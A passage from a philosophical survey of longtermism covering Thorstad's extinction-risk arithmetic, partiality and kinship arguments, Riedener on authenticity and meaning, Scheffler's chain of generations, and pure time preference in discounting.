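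Some moral theorists would reject this case because they refuse to add up tiny benefits to enormous numbers of people. On their view, if a donation improves each future person's prospects by less than a trillionth, none of those people has a claim that competes with the claim of a child who will otherwise die of malaria. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same principle would excuse a Briton from fighting in the Second World War, since one more soldier did almost nothing for any particular person. They concede in a footnote that their examples do not involve passing up a chance to save many identified people. This is a gap in their reply, though bednet donors don't know whose lives they are saving either. Others would object that we owe more to our contemporaries, an objection based on relationships rather than the size of the benefits.

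The duty is also narrow. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, points out that it applies only in the most important decisions. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, think the standard argument supports only a "minimal" longtermism, on which philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to a few risks from technology. This might take less than 2 percent of world output, after which further money could again do more good if spent on bednets.

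### The arithmetic of survival

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument but disputes their calculations. Many longtermists think that existential risk is high. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a higher level of risk often makes reducing it less important.

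He begins with a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction, after which there is no more value. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

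If r is 20 percent, this comes to 4v, so the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1 percent, it comes to 999v.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. Getting through this century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The action raises the chance of getting through by fr, so the gain is

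fr × v/r = fv

With r at 20 percent and f at 50 percent, this century's risk falls to 10 percent and the value of the future rises by 0.5v, from 4v to 4.5v. Halving a risk of 2 percent would also add 0.5v, because the risk is a tenth as large but survival is worth ten times as much. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only v.

Half a century of human life is still hugely valuable, but nobody can halve existential risk for the price of a few bednets. At ten billion lives per century and a constant 20 percent risk, preventing extinction this century would save 50 billion expected lives, rather than the 10¹⁴ in the restricted estimate. This divides every figure in that column of the table by 2,000. Pandemic spending would then save about 0.00001 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets, while AI spending would still save about twice as many as bednets.

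The restricted estimate is therefore cautious about space travel but not about risk. An expected future of 10,000 centuries requires a constant risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, which is Ord's figure for natural risks alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes.

Thorstad then tries assumptions more favourable to reducing risk. If later centuries are better or more populous, so that the nth century is worth n times v, halving this century's 20 percent risk gains 2.5v. If value grows with the square of n, the gain is 22.5v. If every century is worth v but someone could halve the risk in all of them, the gain is 5v. In each case the gain is larger when r is smaller, so pessimism about risk still weakens the case for reducing it.

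A high constant risk has much the same effect as a valuation horizon. At 20 percent a century, nearly half of what we gain by surviving this century comes within the first three centuries, and almost none comes after 5,000 years. Later people still count equally, but the expected benefits shrink because there will probably be nobody around to enjoy them. Thorstad suggests that opponents of longtermism could rely on this risk instead of pure time preference, which discounts benefits only because they come later.

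### The time of perils

The result changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" when they acquire the power to destroy themselves, and that those which learn to control it become much safer. Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, counting this one, and that the risk then falls permanently from r to a much lower level s. A safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by f now gains

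fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than v. The rest is the chance that the action saves humanity this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent, halving this century's 20 percent risk gains 80v instead of 0.5v. Thorstad tabulates the results for cuts of a tenth; for a cut of half they are five times as large:

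| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8v | 1.8v | 0.6v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 80v | 14v | 1.9v | 0.5v |
| 0.01% | 800v | 135v | 15v | 0.5v |

The effect is large only if the danger ends soon. Suppose someone has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but will have a long and happy life if she survives. She should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted all year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did today, and might do better to enjoy the time she had.

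Thorstad finds little support for a short "time of perils", in which extinction risk is high now but will soon fall. People think the risk is high now because of new technology, and future technology will presumably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how this would make us safe. Taking international unity as an example, he argues that many countries already contain 5 percent of the world's population, so a world government would answer to at most twenty times as many people as their governments do. That might make it care twenty times as much about extinction, but a fall in risk from 20 percent to 0.1 percent would be two-hundredfold.

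Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more precise economic argument. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so a sensible society would move workers and research into safety. In his model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but notes that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth could push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, but in practice each country would like the others to pay for safety. Greaves and Tarsney doubt Aschenbrenner's further conclusion that faster growth makes us safer, because faster growth could bring advanced AI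 before its developers' values have had time to improve.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but an engineered plague or a hostile AI system could probably reach the settlers too. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but we are many millennia from building them. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, for instance if one system were given the power to manage every other risk. This is a large gap in his case, because an AI system that could hunt down settlers on Mars could presumably also protect them if its aims were good.

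Longtermists can also reply that the hypothesis needn't be likely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a modest chance of getting risk down to almost zero restores the high stakes. Suppose a person gives 1 percent probability to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 percent per century, and otherwise expects a constant 20 percent. Halving this century's risk then gains about 8.5v, seventeen times as much as in the simple model. If the later risk were one in a million, the gain would be about 800v.

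The constant-risk model also implies that humanity will almost certainly not survive into the distant future. At 20 percent a century, the chance of lasting a billion years is one in a number with nearly a million digits. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity lasting that long. This seems right, and it is a good reason to give lasting safety some probability. But it doesn't settle whether that probability should be 1 percent or one in a billion, and the gain from reducing existential risk depends almost entirely on that choice. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors brings the value of reducing this risk well below the leading estimates, so a small probability of lasting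 safety may have to offset several reductions in value at once.

### Long shots

Greaves and MacAskill accept that this reliance on small probabilities may be where their argument fails. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but choosing it almost certainly means letting a thousand people die and saving no one. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2020) imagines a mugger who uses research on existential risk and humanity's potential to exploit a person who always maximises expected value.

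Such gambles are surprisingly hard to fault. Greaves and MacAskill give an argument, taken from Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in which we start with a guaranteed benefit and make a series of trades. Each trade slightly lowers the chance of winning and greatly increases the prize. Suppose each one multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives saved by ten. Every trade looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 of them the chance is below one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than the guaranteed benefit. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to refuse one of the trades however large the prize became.

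Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities in their case for longtermism are not so small. People wear helmets to guard against a risk of death that is roughly one in a million for a 35-mile bike ride. Greaves and MacAskill think that a society spending $1 billion on AI safety would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. An individual's $10,000 donation would have a proportional chance of one in ten billion, and they concede that few ordinary decisions depend on odds that low.

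This reply addresses only the chance that an action prevents a catastrophe, not the chance that the future will be enormous if the catastrophe is prevented. Estimates of 10²⁴ lives or more may also depend on unlikely scenarios. Someone who ignored very small probabilities might have to disregard future lives spread across the Milky Way while still counting a million years of life on Earth. She still wouldn't be ignoring lives because they come after a certain date, since she would also ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives tomorrow.

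### Whether new lives are a benefit

The sums so far count each additional happy life as a benefit. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, notes that it is controversial whether adding good lives to the population is good in itself. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who are never conceived do not miss out on anything, so on this view extinction is bad only for the people it kills.

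This changes the numbers enormously. Spending $250 billion to cut the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1 in 2.2 million would save an expected 3,600 or so of the eight billion people alive today. Spending the same amount on bednets would save more than 60 million, if their benefits scale up as Greaves and MacAskill assume. The pandemic figure leaves out the benefit of stopping smaller outbreaks, but better health systems would have to stop a great many of them to match bednets.

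Greaves and MacAskill reply that some far-future benefits don't come from adding people. If a dictator or an AI system took permanent control of the world, there might be just as many people as otherwise, but with much worse lives. Preventing this would be good even on most views that give no value to extra lives. Even if human life were bad on the whole, preventing it would still be good, because a bad future can be made less bad.

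Large interventions also change who is born. People meet different partners and have children at different times, so after some generations two policies produce two different populations. On a strict person-affecting view, the people in the better future are not better off than they would have been, because under the other policy they would not have existed. Greaves and MacAskill think this is a good reason to reject the strict view, which would also imply that climate policy does not benefit most of the people it is supposed to protect. Less strict versions compare each person in one future with a counterpart in the other, even if the two are different people. On these versions, preventing a permanent tyranny is good, but extinction is still no worse for the generations who would never be born.

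A person-affecting view can therefore remove most of the far future's weight for reasons unrelated to its date or the size of the universe. The view applies equally to a child a couple might conceive next month, and it allows some outcomes in the year one million to matter as much as any today. A councillor who accepted a less strict version could still vote to bury the toxic waste in the deep site if she expected the same number of people to live above the shallow site whether or not it leaked.

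## The view that concern should follow human relationships and timescales

One of the councillors who had to bury the poisonous waste thought that deaths in a million years would be as bad as deaths today, but that a council should put the people of its own city and century first. The longtermist case so far doesn't show that he is wrong. Most people think this way about their families. A woman who pays for her son's schooling rather than a stranger's doesn't believe her son is worth more, and she expects the other child's parents to put their own family first too.

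Partiality means giving more weight to people with whom one has a special relationship. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen uses it to answer the philosopher Simon Caney, who argues that a person's place in time cannot make her more deserving or her needs more pressing. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower moral status. Even if people in the year one million have the same moral status as we do, it wouldn't follow that we must care about them equally.

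A supporter of human-scale concern can therefore accept a longtermist's whole ranking of outcomes. She adds that much of what we owe one another comes from family, friendship, gratitude and shared work. These ties connect people whose lives overlap, and they weaken over the centuries. She may also say that they do a lot to make life worth living, and that morality would require us to give up too much if they could affect our decisions only when our options were equally good for the far future.

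### Kinship

The economist Nicholas Stern thought that partiality was the only ethical argument with "some traction" for a positive rate of pure time preference. Mogensen defends a version of this argument based on kinship. The next generation will be our children, or our nieces and nephews, and by common sense we may favour them strongly. Our grandchildren have a weaker claim on us, and later generations a weaker one still. On this view, the reason for the discount is family distance, and dates are only a rough guide to it.

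Derek Parfit noticed a limit on this argument. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so even our remotest descendants should count for at least as much as strangers alive now. Suppose a mother gives a stranger a weight of 1 and her child a weight of 500, and the extra 499 halves with each generation. Her descendants in the tenth generation would have a weight of about 2, and those in the twentieth about 1.001. Her concern would fall steeply for a few centuries and then stay almost level for ever.

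The minimum weight we should give future people depends on how much we may favor our own group over strangers alive today. Discounting the welfare of people 500 years from now at 1.5 percent a year would mean putting a benefit to one of us ahead of the same benefit to each of 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests never giving future people a weight below 1/500.

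On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, giving each future life 1/500 of the weight of a present one would still make the future count as much as 200 billion present lives, or 25 times the number of people alive. The discount would reverse some closer comparisons. NASA's asteroid survey did twice as well as bednets on that estimate, but with the discount it would do about 250 times worse. Spending on AI safety would still do eight times better than bednets.

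Kinship also links each of us to only some future people. A citizen of a rich country might have to choose between paying for clean water in a poor country today and cutting emissions to help people who will live there in 200 years. If she has no relatives there, kinship gives her no reason to prefer the present inhabitants to the future ones.

Mogensen's solution is to ask what all living people should do together. He imagines that Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter, and a stranger to both women are drowning. Hiroko and Nadezhda can save two of the three, but only if they cooperate. Hiroko has no reason of her own to prefer Nadezhda's daughter to the stranger, but the two women together clearly have most reason to save their children. Similarly, humanity as a whole might have reason to favour the next generation, because everyone in it will be the child of somebody alive now.

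He leaves open whether humanity is organised enough to have reasons as a group. Even if it is, this doesn't justify a steeper discount. If we discovered human beings on another planet, we would owe them some concern even though they were not related to anyone here, and we lack such neighbours only by chance.

Mogensen also asks whether we are required to discount for kinship or only permitted to. A parent who can afford an expensive present for her child may buy it, or she may buy a cheaper one and give the difference to children in extreme poverty. She would deserve criticism only if her own child meant no more to her than any other. He infers that we may have to give nearer generations some priority over later ones, but much less than we are allowed to give them. Nothing requires us to put ourselves ahead of our descendants. He accepts that people alive today may have to make very great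 sacrifices for future people.

### Riedener on authenticity and meaning

Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter of the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, looks for a stronger limit. He begins with a choice for the United States between helping Ukraine resist Russia's invasion and spending the money on making AI safer. As he understands longtermism, it implies that Americans should decide almost entirely by the effects over the next millions of years, so the 43 million Ukrainians would hardly matter. He accepts the longtermists' enormous numbers and tiny probabilities, and rejects only the premise that we should care as much about far-future people (those living tens of thousands of years from now) as about people alive now or in the next couple of centuries.

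Riedener doesn't think we should care less about something merely because it happens later. If the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years without anybody noticing, you would have just as much reason today to buy your partner a present for tomorrow. He considers kinship, gratitude, compensation and friendship more plausible grounds for caring less about the far future, but none of them removes our ordinary concern for strangers. If we could affect a quadrillion strangers, that concern would still outweigh almost anything else. He therefore needs a reason to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive today.

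He assumes an objective list theory of welfare, on which things such as friendship, achievement and virtue are good for a person at least partly regardless of whether she enjoys or wants them. He also assumes that life in the far future will be radically different from ours, in ways we can neither foresee nor do much to influence.

Riedener's first argument concerns a woman called Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne. She lectures and runs retreats, but she finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy. She feels at home only in her dance classes. Riedener thinks her life is inauthentic because she acts on a value she doesn't genuinely appreciate. To appreciate a value, a person has to care about it in more than her outward behaviour, and to care about what makes the thing valuable. Someone who has lost his sense of taste to Covid can't appreciate a pumpkin soup in this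 way. He may not be wrong to compliment the chef, but he has less reason to do it.

We can't guess what most of the pleasures and achievements of far-future people will be, so we can only aim at their welfare in the abstract. They might, for example, sense magnetic fields and love a kind of music, baffling to us, in which performers move magnets around the audience. Riedener compares aiming at their welfare in the abstract to celebrating Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* without knowing whether it is a book of philosophy, a painting or an orphanage. A donor to Oxfam doesn't know exactly whom she will help either, but she has a good idea of what makes their lives go well.

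The argument from meaning begins with a sperm donor called Egan. Djamila, a woman in Buenos Aires, raises the resulting child, Imani, by herself and with great devotion. Egan meets Imani when she is fifty and announces that her good life gives his life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. This seems false, and Riedener argues that it would be false even if Egan had known from the sperm bank's records that the child would probably do well. It would also be false if he had greatly influenced her life by accident, for instance by hailing a taxi that would otherwise have run her over.

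Riedener's explanation is that doing good adds meaning to a person's life to the extent that the good expresses her values, talents or character. Imani's friendships and her love of the accordion owe a great deal to the kind of person Djamila is. Someone who gives money to AI safety might help bring about a marvellous life in a million years, but hardly anything about that life would express who she was. Riedener thinks claiming otherwise would be like saying that our enjoyment of classical music gives as much meaning to a Neanderthal's life as the warmth she showed her own children.

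His conclusion is fairly moderate. Most people do nothing for the sake of the far future, so they could do much more for it without making their lives inauthentic or meaningless. He thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety. He denies only that the people around us should serve as tie-breakers when our options are equally good for the far future.

A fixed discount would not support even this, because a large enough population could outweigh it. Riedener therefore claims that in some contexts our contemporaries come first, no matter how many far-future people are at stake. He describes an Eritrean politician, Kaya, who has devoted herself to her country's schools. If she chose her job, her votes and even her small lies by their effects on the far future, her life would have little to do with anything she could appreciate or directly influence. He admits that it is hard to say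 where this priority begins.

The argument from authenticity works less well for suffering than for unfamiliar joys. Riedener concedes that if pleasure were all that mattered, we could care authentically about pleasure in the far future. But someone who holds an objective list theory of well-being can also count pain as bad for people. We know why it is bad to die from poisoned groundwater, even if we have no idea why anyone would enjoy a magnet concert.

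Longtermists can also reply that the basic goods may last even if their forms change. People in the Stone Age missed their friends, even though they could not have imagined the video calls we now use to keep in touch. Riedener thinks it would still be inauthentic to promote Arnold Schönberg's music out of a general regard for art if you found the music unnerving. This seems right about music lovers, but people often promote goods they can't appreciate because they care about somebody who can. A man who hates opera may buy his mother a ticket without being inauthentic. Riedener could answer that the man knows his mother and will see her enjoy herself, whereas nobody today can know the people of the year one million.

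Riedener calculates that if there is even a one-in-10,000 chance that some of our descendants will live much as we do, a longtermist action with a one-in-a-billion chance of success might still affect an expected 100 billion people like us. He doubts that the chance is high enough, and points out that our influence on them would still be too indirect to give our lives much meaning. But the possibility of such descendants shows that his argument from authenticity depends on how unfamiliar future lives are rather than when they are lived, so it would apply to a society that changed beyond recognition within 300 years but not to one that hardly changed in a million.

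Riedener credits another objection to Jacob Barrett, an editor of the collection. Few things seem more meaningful than trying to protect humanity's long-term future, so it is odd to say that a life devoted to this would lack meaning. Riedener agrees that people might care authentically about the flourishing of humanity as a species, but replies that this value doesn't depend on the number of future people, so it is unlikely to outweigh everything else.

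### Scheffler and the chain of generations

Samuel Scheffler thinks that we care about posterity mainly because of our attachments to humanity and to the things we value. In *The Significance of Future Generations*, Altshuler (2020) explains two thought experiments from Scheffler's 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*. In the doomsday scenario, you live out your natural life, but an asteroid destroys all life on Earth thirty days after you die. In the infertility scenario, which comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but no more children are born.

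Scheffler believes that most of us would be dismayed and see much less point in many of the things we do. A cancer researcher would have little reason to continue, since a cure would probably come too late to help anyone. Brewers and rabbinical scholars might also lose heart, because people who love a tradition usually want somebody to carry it on. The prospect of our own deaths doesn't demoralise us nearly as much. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own.

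He uses this to explain why we have reasons to care about future generations that don't depend on a duty of benevolence or on adding up future people's welfare. We want the things we value to last, and they can't last without people to value them. Because our successors help give our lives value, we have reason to leave them something in return. Many of our projects also show a love of humanity.

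Critics think Scheffler exaggerates how much we would lose. Harry Frankfurt argues that making art and having friends would still be worthwhile, and Susan Wolf suggests that our relationships might become more important. Scheffler accepts that many activities would keep some of their value.

In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman asks how people ought to react to the news that humanity will end, rather than how they would. He imagines an artist, Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-evening exhibition when she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so she would be mistaken to think her work less worthwhile because nobody will carry on the tradition of sculpting. Timmerman argues that most people could find enough other meaningful projects to make up for the ones they lost. If so, self-interest gives us less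 reason to want successors than Scheffler's examples suggest, though it could still be appropriate to lament the end of humanity.

It is harder to say whether attachment to future generations limits how far ahead our concern extends. If the asteroid were due a thousand years after your death instead of thirty days, the cancer researcher could go back to work, and the brewer would have plenty of time to train apprentices. If we cared about posterity only because our present projects depend on it, a few centuries of it might be enough.

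Attachment to the chain of generations itself has no such limit. Writing about nuclear war in 1961, the political thinker Hans Morgenthau described creative people as belonging to "an unbroken chain emerging from the past and reaching into the future". The people alive just before the asteroid arrived would face the doomsday scenario themselves. If we care about them, we have reason to want them to have successors, who will want successors of their own. The fact that the chain can't last for ever is no reason to be content with an early end.

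The number of future people matters less to someone with this attachment than it does to longtermists. The chain is unbroken whether 10 billion or a trillion people are born each century, so she has a strong reason to help prevent extinction, but much less reason to help fill the galaxy. Her reason also depends on the attachment, whereas longtermists think that we should protect future people whether or not we love humanity.

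### Membership of a community

A person attached to particular traditions might stop caring about her successors if they abandoned all those traditions. Community theories make a related claim about obligation. Martin Golding in the 1970s and Avner de-Shalit in the 1990s linked the obligations we have to future people with membership of a moral community that spans generations. On de-Shalit's view, as described in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021), we should give priority to people closer in time to the extent that they belong more fully to our community.

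On this view, our obligations weaken as shared culture fades, and how quickly that happens depends on history. A country whose laws and customs last for a thousand years would have strong obligations to its citizens throughout that time, whereas a revolution might weaken those ties within a generation. Awkwardly, the view implies that if a tyranny locked in its values forever, its people would have stronger obligations to the far future than a free society has, because they would still share a culture with their remotest descendants.

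We have duties even to people who don't share our culture. For example, we shouldn't let a tribe that has never met outsiders starve if we can easily help. Lloyd uses our general duty to save strangers to argue that concern for the future can't fade to nothing. He defends the view that closeness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. But if this duty could weaken without limit as people become more distant in time, saving one person today would be better than saving a billion people far enough in the future, which he finds extremely implausible. He thinks closeness in time strengthens our duty to save people in the way that friendship does, and that the general duty remains however distant they are.

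Any concern that follows relationships will shift as the relationships change. People in the year 2500 will favour their own neighbours, perhaps against our wishes. Lloyd doesn't see this as a flaw. He imagines a man who wants his new charity to fund a museum in honour of his wife's archaeological discoveries. A reliable oracle tells the man that his wife will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher. The man knows he will then have a strong reason to spend the money on cancer research, but today he has a reason to commit it to the museum. Mogensen makes a similar point about generations, which consist of different people with different loyalties.

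### What people care about

Lloyd also discusses a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which 64 percent of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Given a choice between saving 300 people in the present generation and saving 100 in each of three generations, 80 percent preferred to spread the benefit. Other answers favoured saving lives sooner. The median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives 100 years from now to be as good as saving 100 this year. When respondents could save either 100 people now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years, 54 percent chose the first option, which would save fewer people overall.

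These answers need not conflict. As Lloyd says, people who call two deaths "equally bad" are comparing outcomes, and they may still believe they have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier death. Frederick warned that respondents might have doubted whether the distant benefits would arrive. Simply being offered a trade between present and future lives may also have led them to think that future lives should count for less.

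Psychologists Matthew Coleman and David DeSteno of Northeastern University tested whether empathy declines with time. Nautilus' *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don’t Exist Yet* (2024) describes their four experiments. In two of them, they randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to think about someone who would break an ankle or have trouble breathing, either now or in 25 years. Participants agreed that the pain was just as bad whenever it happened, but cared less about it when it was in the future.

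In a third experiment, about 2,500 people could give up to $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, which works to reduce pollution. Those who read that its work would help people 200 years from now chose to give less than those who read that it would help people today. The researchers had told everyone that they would carry out only five participants' choices, so few people could expect to lose money by giving. Participants may also have thought that a donation was less likely to do any good after 200 years.

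In another experiment, with more than 1,100 people, the gap in empathy disappeared when participants vividly imagined the future suffering. This suggests that empathy declines at least partly because distant people are hard to picture, rather than because of a settled belief that we owe them less.

Some people do report equal concern for all future generations, however distant, a disposition psychologists call impartial intergenerational beneficence. Manalili, Law and colleagues examined it in *The Motivation to Protect Future Generations as a Source of Meaning*, as part of three studies with 1,940 participants in total. People who were more motivated to help future generations reported more meaning in their lives and greater satisfaction, even after the researchers allowed for how much they thought about their own futures. They did not report less anxiety or depression.

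This might seem to contradict Riedener, but the studies found only correlations, and people with fulfilling lives may have more concern to spare for others. Riedener is also interested in how much meaning a life has, which may differ from how much it seems to have. Egan felt that Imani's happiness gave his life a great deal of meaning, but Riedener argues that he was wrong.

All of these studies describe what people care about rather than what they should care about. If a survey found that most people cared little about foreigners, that would not prove that foreigners have a weak claim to help.

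### Governments

Most of these arguments fit individuals better than governments. Riedener begins and ends with the United States, but a country doesn't have a life that could become inauthentic or meaningless. An official would be doing her job badly if she cut the budget for storing nuclear waste because she couldn't relate to the people it would protect. Riedener could reply that a government acts for its citizens, who may reasonably want to see their own values in what it does. That would justify some support for Ukraine, but it wouldn't excuse ignoring a danger because it was hard to picture.

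The permission to favour one's own children doesn't extend to public office either. A minister may not spend taxes on her daughter the way she may spend her salary. Humanity as a whole could apply Mogensen's argument about kinship, perhaps through the countries that have signed the United Nations climate treaty, since they at least have a procedure for making joint decisions. The community view suits national governments best. A state might owe its future citizens more than it owes foreigners, but it would owe them this for as long as the community lasted, and nobody knows how long that will be.

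### Harming distant people

Parfit held that special relationships make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harm, so kinship can't justify discounting such harms. Mogensen disagrees, arguing that while it may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, you would have a much stronger reason not to divert it if the one person were your child.

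The example shows that a relationship can make it worse to harm someone, but it doesn't show that we may harm people we have no relationship with. Partiality gives people much more freedom to withhold help than to do harm. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons instead of buying bednets for strangers, but it would be wrong for him to save money for the lessons by dumping chemicals in another town's river.

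Lloyd reports that some people think closeness in time makes an even bigger difference to the duty not to kill than to the duty to save. He bases this on conversations rather than a study, and he leaves open whether the two duties should have the same discount.

Mogensen notes that large policies change who is born, so on some accounts a leak from the council's shallow site might not harm the people living above it. But he accepts that their suffering would still matter. The argument about harm would apply to a leak in 300 years too, so it gives no special reason to disregard the far future.

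Riedener suggests in a note that we may be less responsible for bad outcomes in the distant future because they express less of our character, an argument he calls promising but controversial. The argument seems a poor excuse for the councillor, who read the geologists' report and voted for the cheap site anyway. He would control almost nothing about the lives of the people above the site, but if they died from the poison, their deaths would express his priorities. His loyalty to his own city and century might justify spending the budget on the city's hospitals instead of on a shelter for people in the year one million, but it justifies much less well burying poison where he expects it to kill them.

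## Whether lateness alone can reduce value

The councillor thought a death in a million years less bad than a death today simply because it would happen later. She didn't appeal to loyalty to her city or dispute what the geologists said. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, expressed a similar view in 1925 but condemned it in print three years later.

At 22, Frank Ramsey told the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, that he attached little importance to physical size, as Mellor relates in *Better than the Stars* (1978). He said that stars can't think or love, and that he took no credit for weighing nearly seventeen stone. He pictured the world "drawn in perspective, and not like a model to scale", with human beings in the foreground, and he treated time the same way. One day the world will cool and everything will die, he said, but "its present value at compound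 discount is almost nothing". Compound discount takes off the same percentage every year. The talk appeared after his death as the epilogue to his *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931).

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey worked out how much of its income a nation should save. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones, arguing that discounting them is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

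Ramsey may have changed his mind between the talk and the 1928 paper, or he may have presented a more respectable view for a journal. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, mentions both possibilities but prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey gave his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. The talk supports Akao's suggestion, because Ramsey introduced these remarks as a matter of feeling rather than fact and used the discount to stop a gloomy prospect from spoiling the present. He wasn't deciding whether to prevent anything, but a city council is, so the 1928 paper is the one that bears on its vote.

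### What goes into a discount rate

Economists usually discount goods, such as money or food, and they have several reasons for doing so that have nothing to do with lateness as such. The standard formula, which bears Ramsey's name, keeps the reasons apart:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which society should discount extra consumption. δ (delta) is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later. g is the growth rate of average consumption, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Another pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

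The formula comes from asking when a small sacrifice now is worth making for a gain later. Each year, an extra pound loses a fraction ηg of its usefulness because people are getting richer, and the good it does loses a further fraction δ of its weight. An investment therefore has to earn at least ηg + δ a year to avoid lowering total welfare. With growth of 2 percent a year, people a century from now would be about seven times as rich as we are. If η is 1, £100 would then do about as much good as £14 does today, even if δ is zero and everyone's welfare counts equally.

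Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* lists the inputs that various economists have used. In 2008 William Nordhaus took δ as 1 percent, η as 2 and growth as 2 percent, which gives a discount rate of 5 percent, with four of the five points coming from growth. Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent, 1 and 1.3 percent, which gives 1.4 percent. Preventing $1 million of climate damage a century from now would be worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate but only about $7,600 at Nordhaus's. A French government report of 2005 reached 4 percent with no pure time preference. So we can infer very little from a high discount rate about whether its author thinks later people matter less.

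The growth term can't set a date after which the future stops mattering. Consumption growing at 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would increase by a factor of about 10⁸⁶, which is more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth must therefore slow or stop. If our descendants became poorer than we are, the term would turn negative, and an extra sack of grain would count for more in their time than in ours. The term also applies to goods rather than lives, because a rich person loses no less by dying than a poor person does.

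Some of what economists include in δ isn't pure time preference either. Stern's 0.1 percent allows for the chance that humanity will be extinct. Such a risk, like the one in Thorstad's model, makes the death in the year one million less likely, not less bad. Interest also makes earlier money worth more. Ramsey pointed out that anyone who can lend at 5 percent should be equally pleased with £100 now and £105 in a year, whatever she thinks about the value of next year's happiness.

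### What 1 percent a year amounts to

Once these other reasons are out of the way, the councillor needs a positive rate on welfare itself. The weight of a life t years from now is 1 divided by (1 + δ) to the power t, and small rates have enormous effects:

| Years from now | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% | δ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴³ | 0.00005 | 0.37 |
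| 1 million | 10⁻⁴³²¹ | 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 10⁻⁴³ |

At an annual discount rate of 1 percent, saving one person today is better than saving 20,000 people in a thousand years. For people living in 10,000 years, the equivalent number is larger than the total of human lives in the longtermists' scenario of a settled Milky Way, unless that total includes digital lives. Even at a hundredth of a percent, Riedener notes, our interests would outweigh those of people in a million years by more than 10⁴³ to one.

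If δ is 1 percent a year, the 10¹⁴ future people in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate together count as about 10 billion, and those born after the first thousand years count as about 480,000. At 0.1 percent, those later people count as about 37 billion. A constant rate gives the whole future roughly the same weight as 1/δ years without discounting, which is a century at 1 percent and a millennium at 0.1 percent.

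This makes a rate of 0.1 percent more attractive than it looks. Someone who adopted it would hardly disadvantage her grandchildren, yet she would have almost no reason to think about the year 20,000. If lateness does reduce value, the rate lets her limit how far ahead she looks without setting a sharp cutoff.

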